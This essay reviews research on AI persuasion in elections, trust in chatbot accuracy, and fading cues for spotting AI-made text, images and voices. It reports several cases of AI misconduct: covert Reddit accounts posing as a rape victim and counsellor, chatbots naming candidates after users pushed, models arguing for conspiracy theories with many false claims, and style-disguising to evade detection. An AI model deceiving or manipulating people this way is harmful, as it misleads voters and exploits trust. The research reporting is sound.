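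An effect of two to three points is about twice that of campaign advertisements in 2016, but far below the roughly ten points by which chatbots moved British opinion on policy issues. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so the subject of a conversation may matter more than which model is used.

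The participants kept seeing real advertisements and news over the following month, so the third of the effect that remained is some evidence that AI's influence can last despite competing messages. The experiment can't show how many voters would have chosen to talk to the chatbot, because the participants had agreed to take part and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew the AI would try to persuade them.

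### The cost of persuading a voter

An earlier study by some of the researchers who later compared seven models put a price on engagement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, first tested two Claude models against persuasive videos on more than 10,000 Americans and found them about equally persuasive. On whether illegal immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, both chatbot and video raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then estimated what each method would cost a real campaign:

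cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people whom it lastingly persuades

The researchers used a price of 5 cents per viewer for advertisements. Viewers at home may look away, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect an unskippable YouTube advertisement would keep. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05.

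Researchers tried to recruit people to talk with chatbots. An advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second advertisement offered a $1 reward. The researchers also priced conversations on the survey site Prolific.

| Method | Cost per viewer or conversation | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
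| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

Simon quotes the journal version's range for chatbots, $48 to $75, as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, but the comparison with advertisements is uneven. Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's survey effect to 1% but left the chatbot's unchanged, although they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. At their prices, an advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of its survey effect that it keeps. At the experts' median of 14%, that is about $7. Advertisements become cheaper than every chatbot method once they keep just over 2%.

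Better models wouldn't easily close that gap. In the later experiments on the same immigration policy, chatbots persuaded about 50% more people than a campaign video did. An improvement of that size would lower the cost of the cheapest chatbot method from $48 to about $32.

Chatbots were also harder to use at scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

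### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used AI to make advertisements and to text voters. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported final spending of $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the advertisements.

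That was still under 3% of spending on all political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI-made advertisements are also a poor test of the skill that the experiments measured, because a viewer can't argue with an advertisement and a campaign may use AI only to make a video more cheaply.

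Texting is a better test because a chatbot can hold a conversation with each voter who replies. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts offered answers from a "virtual assistant", and just over 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

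Companies that sell the service give higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says that 5 to 10% of people respond. He also says his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. These statements could both be true if the firm texted each person several times. For the midterms, Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) on a campaign whose chatbots got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

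| Attempt to start a conversation | Number contacted | Share who engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement with $1 reward | 8,253 people | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin court election | More than 1.1 million people | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | About 1% of texts |
| One midterm campaign | Not given | 1.7% |
| IONCandidate, a texting product, in one campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |

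The last row uses the vendor's own numbers, which TelcoNews reports along with a peak response rate of 4.77%. A better model would do little to raise any of these rates, because voters usually decide whether to engage before the AI is involved. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only after the voter replies.

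### What a 1.7% reply rate implies

Suppose that every voter who replies moves as far as participants did in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points some months later. The average shift across everyone the campaign texted is then

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points at first, and 0.017 × 1.9 = 0.03 points months later

If the next model had an effect of 16 points, the first figure would rise only to 0.27, whereas doubling the reply rate would raise it to 0.44. The reply rate also has far more room to grow, since it could in principle rise nearly sixtyfold, while the rating scale caps the effect per conversation.

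Even 0.22 points is probably too high, because someone who replies "stop" counts as a response but has hardly had a conversation. Tadepalli reports that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If they moved by the full 12.9 points and nobody else moved, the average would be 0.02 to 0.04 points. This assumption is harsh because the conversations in the experiments typically lasted only 14 minutes.

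It is also hard to know whether people who answer campaign texts are easier or harder to persuade than people who sign up for surveys. Some may already support the candidate, which leaves little opinion to change. Others may be undecided voters with a real question, who could be easier to persuade than someone doing a survey for money. A campaign might also benefit without persuading anyone in the conversation, because the chatbot records what voters care about and the campaign can use that in later messages.

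### What the election results can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they paid for most of the AI advertising. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He concludes that AI persuasion doesn't appear to be what moved voters in 2026.

The results do count against a very large effect. If AI advertising had moved the vote ten points towards Republicans after the last polls, something else would have had to move it about fourteen points the other way. But a small effect would be undetectable. If the advertisements gained Republicans 0.2 points, the polls would have missed by 4.2 points without them instead of 4.0. One would expect an effect of that size from less than 3% of the advertising in a general election, since even ordinary campaigning has an average effect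 close to zero.

Comparing results with polls also misses voters who changed their minds early, because October polls would already reflect any support an advertisement won in September. Other late campaigning may have mattered too. Between 12 and 25 October, 93% of the advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's favoured the Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, although Republicans outspent them in Texas and Ohio. Democrats also used AI. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters for him.

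Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* gives another reason to wait: the most important uses of AI in these midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. Its example is Trump's 2016 campaign, which seemed to be neglecting digital methods while working with Cambridge Analytica. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about AI texting. But keeping a method secret isn't evidence that it works, and Cambridge Analytica's methods turned out to be mostly standard.

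A campaign could learn much more from an experiment than from an election result. Randomly choosing whom to text would be inefficient, because about 98% of the people texted would never reply. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the campaign would need survey answers from 125,000 people in each group to get the standard error down to 0.1 points, barely enough to detect a shift of 0.22. It would do better to randomise only the people who reply, giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only explains how to vote. With 5,000 people in each half, about as many as replied in Wisconsin, the standard error would be 0.5 points. That is small enough to easily detect a shift of 12.9 points, and probably one of 1.9, provided that most of them answered the survey afterwards.

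### Covert accounts, failed and successful

Governments and their contractors have also tried AI persuasion secretly. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that the first report covered five operations and that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations used ChatGPT to write the replies themselves.

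These operations failed to get engagement, so they provide almost no information about how persuasive their messages would have been to readers. The five cases also predate several model generations, and OpenAI can report only on operations it catches. Tadepalli adds a more recent case, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody has measured their effect.

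In the covert University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users. They got the engagement that the influence operations lacked because people who ask for counterarguments usually read them.

The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who had written about painful experiences may have believed they were talking to someone who shared them. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

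Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That is a fair point about covert propaganda, but it applies less to a campaign chatbot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant.

### The attention that assistants already have

Simon and Tadepalli both think the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. Simon adds that this obstacle limits good uses as well as bad ones, so a chatbot that could talk people out of smoking would also have trouble finding smokers willing to listen. The low reply rates and the failure of the influence operations support their view.

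Their argument is much weaker for assistants that people already consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Someone who asks an assistant which party has the better plan for the economy has started the conversation and wants to read the answer. If a fifth of voters did this and a slight slant in the answers moved them by one point, the average shift would be 0.2 points, about the same as in the texting campaign example above, where each conversation had an effect of 12.9 points. Tadepalli deliberately limits his argument to AI that communicates opinions directly, and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

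Chatbots' answers can be slanted without anyone intending it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study of how chatbots presented the two parties before the midterms. They presented the Republican economic message of more energy production and cheaper government as a coherent whole, but presented the Democratic arguments as fragments. The study's explanation is that models more readily reproduce a message that a party has repeated consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. A party could therefore influence what chatbots tell voters without contacting any voters itself. The study didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers affected anyone's vote.

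The influence gained from a new model generation therefore depends on who uses it. A campaign that texts strangers benefits only among the one or two in a hundred who reply. A company that runs a popular assistant could apply the same improvement to everyone who asks it about politics. Its users would still hear opposing views from the news and their friends. The company would also be easier to catch than a network of fake accounts, because any journalist can ask the assistant the same question about both parties and publish the answers.

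## A medium that becomes more accurate, and trust that lags behind

A voter who asks an assistant about politics usually wants a correct answer. Getting one depends on the assistant's epistemic capability, which, according to premise 3, also rises with each model generation. If it does, people's sense of how far to trust AI will keep going out of date, just as their defences against persuasion might.

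### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a source in proportion to how often it is right. If a friend's restaurant tips are good four times in five, someone with calibrated trust in the friend expects one bad dinner in five. The right amount of trust can vary with the kind of question, and a new model may improve much more on some kinds than on others.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions, 80 about well-known facts and 20 about local rules, such as a county's deadline for registering to vote. The error counts here are invented:

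| Questions | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 about well-known facts | 16 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| 20 about local rules | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 | 26 (26%) | 12 (12%) |

The old model got about a quarter of its answers wrong. A user who still expects that error rate will trust the new model too little on well-known facts, where it is nearly always right, and too much on local rules, where 40% of its answers are wrong. Hearing that the overall error rate has fallen to 12% would make them trust it even more on local rules.

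Both mistakes are costly. If checking an answer takes 3 minutes and always reveals an error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error > 3 ÷ 20 = 15%

Someone who expects 26% of answers to be wrong therefore checks all 100, which takes 300 minutes. Someone who expects 12% checks none and loses 240 minutes to the 12 errors. A user who knows the error rate for each kind of question checks only the 20 answers about local rules. That takes 60 minutes, and the four remaining errors take up another 80, for a total of 140.

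### Are AI answers becoming more accurate?

Tuning a model to persuade can make it less accurate, but most people just ask chatbots questions. Newer models tend to answer more of these correctly, though some also get more wrong because they decline fewer. In 2025 OpenAI tested two of its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The newer model, o3, answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but it also made up answers to 33%, compared with 16%.

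NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a similar pattern when it asked chatbots about false claims in the news. The share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. But the share they handled correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots declined to respond to 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Experienced users might still have been misled, because when the chatbots did answer, they were wrong about 26% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

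Forecasting gives a cleaner trend, because a model can't have read the answer to a question about the future. ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for the newer GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of 64% would score about 0.13, and one who always gave it 72% would score about 0.08. The institute expected the best models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

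For news, the main evidence is an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. It involved 22 public broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. This figure can include accurate answers with poor sourcing, so it isn't an error rate. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

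The EBU and BBC note in their report that the assistants had nevertheless improved since an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The audit used answers from May and June 2025, but the EBU was still citing it in July 2026 when calling for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Using the 45% figure to describe today's assistants means judging them by models that are more than a year old. Careful grading by journalists in 18 countries takes months, so such audits will often describe models that companies have already replaced.

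### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterms, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six free-to-use models with 2,400 questions about voting in ten states and found a contrast like the one in the invented example. In English, 71% of answers about voting procedures were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Other questions assumed a false or misleading claim, for instance about voting machines or ballots cast by noncitizens, and no model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time. Models probably handle these claims better because fact-checkers have written about them at length, while few people write about a single state's rules for proving identity.

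Chatbots got local details wrong in other tests too. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions, but several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports on more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district 48% of the time.

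The day before the election, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Error rates differed widely between chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) puts them at one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

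Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had asked some of the questions through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

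These results look much better than those from 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the tests used different questions and standards. News Times (2026) reports that a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. That is about three times the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in June, so the choice of test can affect the measured error rate as much as two years of progress.

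### Does trust follow reliability?

People tend to overestimate how often a chatbot is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants were more confident in language models' answers than the answers' accuracy justified. Longer explanations raised their confidence further but were no more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people also have little ability to tell which claims in a conversation are true. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to its links.

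When people do notice an error, they may react too strongly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The distrust may also spread to other systems. In 13 experiments published in 2023, Chiara Longoni and colleagues told people about a mistake by either a government algorithm or a human official. People were more likely to generalize from the algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from the official's mistake to other officials. Someone who caught an early chatbot inventing a quotation might therefore distrust its successors too, though Longoni and colleagues compared different algorithms rather than successive versions of one.

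A model's successes can also mislead people. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a model answer one question predict its performance on others. People expect a system that solves hard problems to solve easy ones too, as a person would, but a language model may not. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them overconfident. A user who hears about the 12% error rate and stops checking local rules is making the same mistake.

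Some people do revise their advice as the models change. One researcher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an ordinary internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He had studied the question, whereas most users can judge only from their own experience, and they rarely learn about the errors they missed.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs and promoting them

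The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from a 2024 *Science* paper by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same approach also works on theories about events that are still unfolding.

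The model had instructions to argue against the conspiracy theories, so AI might be able to promote them just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

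| Model | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it corrected them. Adding the instruction left its ability to correct them roughly unchanged but made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting them, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote when it had to use accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker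 can't catch by checking claims one at a time.

A more accurate model therefore isn't automatically safer, since it also has more true facts to select from. How it uses them depends on its training. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the same experiment usually followed the instruction.

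The truth did have an advantage in two respects. When Costello and colleagues told misled participants about the deception and had the AI correct its false claims, participants' belief in the theory fell below its starting point. However, the correction came immediately, and outside an experiment it may come much later or not at all. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but did not clearly rise after an AI argued for it.

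The experiments also give reason to doubt that trust follows reliability. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people it misled and by 0.37 among those it corrected. The misled group also rated its arguments stronger. This may be because the AI was supporting something they already half believed. The ratings went the other way when the researchers pooled all four experiments, so misleading people doesn't always raise their trust more than correcting them does, but it evidently doesn't have to lower it.

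### AI as the audience's own checker

Anyone with a chatbot can ask it to check a speech, an advertisement or another chatbot's answer, which no reader could ask of a pamphlet. If AI keeps getting more accurate, each generation will be better at this checking, so some of the improvement will help people guard against false claims. In a poll that Anchor Change describes, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

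There is some evidence that chatbots can give people accurate information. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories, such as one that blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a monastery in Kyiv. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were also more likely than four search engines to challenge the stories. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. But Full Fact (2026) got false claims from several models even after it had published articles correcting those claims.

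Access to a good checker is unequal, even among free models. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, the share of accurate and complete answers was 16 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 gave such answers to 89% of questions in English, while Meta's model did so for 38% in Spanish. A checker also helps only people who think to use it, and a committed believer in a conspiracy theory may never ask.

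Asking a second chatbot helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%, so the second catches nine in ten of the first one's errors. But if six in ten of those errors come from a website that both rely on, it catches at most four in ten. Schaul and Duncan found that many errors in the voter guides came from websites that also appeared to be AI-generated. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. A second opinion may therefore become less useful as models improve, although there would also be fewer errors to catch.

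People also need to know which checker to trust, and the ranking can change with every release. Someone who picked a chatbot because it did well in last year's audit may now be using a different model under the same name. Trying it out may not reveal the problem, since people rated an AI highly even when it was misleading them. Some questions are better checked against a source that doesn't depend on the model. A voter can confirm a registration deadline on the state's election website, for example, but ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to those websites less than half the time when the States United Democracy Center tested them.

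## Why signs of AI-generated text, images and voices stop working

People who can't check a claim may judge it by whether a person or an AI produced it. They often rely on signs of AI authorship, which are features more common in AI output than in human work, such as a favoured word or a hand with six fingers. A sign stops working when that difference disappears, which can happen because developers remove the defect or habit, users edit it out, or people pick up the habit themselves.

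### How a sign loses its value

Suppose a reader thinks a text is equally likely to come from a person or an AI, and then notices a particular phrase in it. In that case,

chance that AI wrote it = share of AI texts with the phrase ÷ (share of AI texts with it + share of human texts with it)

The figures in this table are invented:

| | Old rates | New rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts with the phrase | 60% | 10% |
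| Human texts with the phrase | 5% | 8% |
| Chance of AI if the phrase is there | 92% | 56% |
| Chance of AI if the phrase is missing | 30% | 49% |

The phrase becomes a weaker sign of AI writing mostly because AI texts use it less. If people had picked up the phrase but AI had kept using it as before, a reader who found it could still be 88% sure that AI wrote the text.

A reader who doesn't know that the rates have changed will be 92% sure that AI wrote a text with the phrase, when they should be 56% sure, and may accuse a human writer of using AI. They will also be 70% sure that a person wrote any text without the phrase, when the odds are now about even.

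### Mistaken rules of thumb

Some popular signs never worked. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by a person or by a language model from before ChatGPT. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Paying them for correct answers or telling them how they were doing made almost no difference.

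Readers trying to spot AI-written profiles took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although AI profiles mentioned family just as often. Nonsense and repetition did point to AI, and a rule using only those two signs would have been right 59% of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues then picked AI profiles that fitted these mistaken rules. Readers thought a human had written them 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles that people had written. Anyone who knows which signs the public looks for can use them to make AI text more convincing.

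### The rise and fall of "delve"

For a while, the word "delve" was a sign of AI-generated text. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" and its variants appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Of 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026, including "underscore", which kept rising.

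Researchers disagree about why "delve" declined. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that its use in preprint abstracts began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified several such words as signs of AI-generated text. They think authors started editing the words out, because a change in the models would have shown up later. Kosch and colleagues instead attribute the decline to newer models, because only some of the words declined. But authors may have removed only the words they had heard about, and Kosch and colleagues' data come from an annual conference, so they can't show in which month the decline began.

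There is direct evidence that the models changed too. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had older and newer models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and the newer models had largely dropped "delve" and "intricate". Editing may therefore have started the decline, and newer models may have kept the words from coming back. Editing takes little effort, since a user can tell the model which words to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four words, it used them much less but did not stop entirely.

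The words typical of AI-generated text have changed. Newer models tend to use "via" and "beyond" in titles, and Geng and colleagues found both words rising in real titles from 2025. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, "showcase" fell by 34% between the first and second halves of 2025, while "paradigm" rose by 78%. Word use has also shifted in Korean. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) found a verb meaning "suggest" in 21% of abstracts from 2026, against an expected 5%. A Korean model from late 2024 tended to use the same words as foreign models of that time, so the words a model uses most seem to depend more on when it came out than on who made it.

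People have also picked up words typical of ChatGPT. Klebanov (2025) reports in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak* that "delve", "meticulous" and "adept" have become more common in human language. Research that Lee describes found such words rising even in unscripted speech, where people could not have pasted in ChatGPT's text. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* shows the same trend across 490,000 web pages, although AI may have written some of them.

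### Readers who can still tell

People who often write with AI can be very good at recognising AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who regularly used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones. Over five rounds of tests, the majority vote of these five was correct for 299 of 300 articles.

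OpenAI released a new model, o1-pro, while the study was under way. One of the five experts had caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles even after paraphrasing, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's, and none when the researchers also had o1-pro disguise its style. This expert had treated informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another expert, who relied heavily on words typical of AI and had never used Claude, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones in the same round. The majority vote stayed reliable because the five experts relied on different signs.

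Most people do much worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, and only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI news from human news. But about 98% of their texts came from AI, which leaves only around 50 judgements of human writing. The models also included the older GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. None of these results shows how well people would do with models from late 2026.

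### Hands, lettering and faces

Early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers and turned lettering into gibberish. Midjourney's version 5, released in March 2023, was much better at hands. Lettering took longer to improve. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released later that year, could often render a short phrase, and OpenAI's image generator of March 2025 could render much longer text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the progress by giving the same prompt, for a person presenting a diagram of cell division, to four generators released between 2022 and November 2025.

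A sign in video disappeared in a similar way. In 2018, Siwei Lyu and colleagues reported that people in deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) rarely blinked because the software had learned from photographs of people with their eyes open. Deepfakes in which people blinked appeared soon afterwards.

How well people now detect AI-generated images depends heavily on which images they see. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults on AI portraits modelled on real photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) chose difficult cases. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports on a test in which about 2,200 people judged faces, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested people on video. Random guessing would score 50% in each test.

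| Test | What people judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Real portraits, and AI ones from July 2025 | 85% |
| Pavão | Real photographs and difficult Midjourney images | 54% |
| Science News | 200 real and fake faces | About 50% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Real and deepfake videos | 76% |

The 85% comes from generators that are now more than a year old, and the figure varies widely by age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports 88.5% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties.

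The follow-up also compared people's accuracy with the signs they said they had used. Of nine visual signs, only skin and surface texture was associated with higher accuracy, by about 4 percentage points. People who said they checked the eyes or looked for garbled text did worse than others of the same age and sex. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people kept using those signs after they stopped working.

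Viewers may not notice when they are doing badly. In the video test, people were right about 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real or AI, listeners recognised the AI voices about 60% of the time.

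Other evidence also suggests that people are somewhat better than chance at detecting AI-generated voices, though not reliably. *As good as chance* pooled experiments found up to October 2024 and put average accuracy for audio at 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 83%, so the true average could be below chance. In June 2026, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues reported in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people were above chance with both faces and voices, but that being good at one did not make someone good at the other. Practice with pictures may therefore do little to help people detect AI-generated voices on the telephone.

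### False accusations and false confidence

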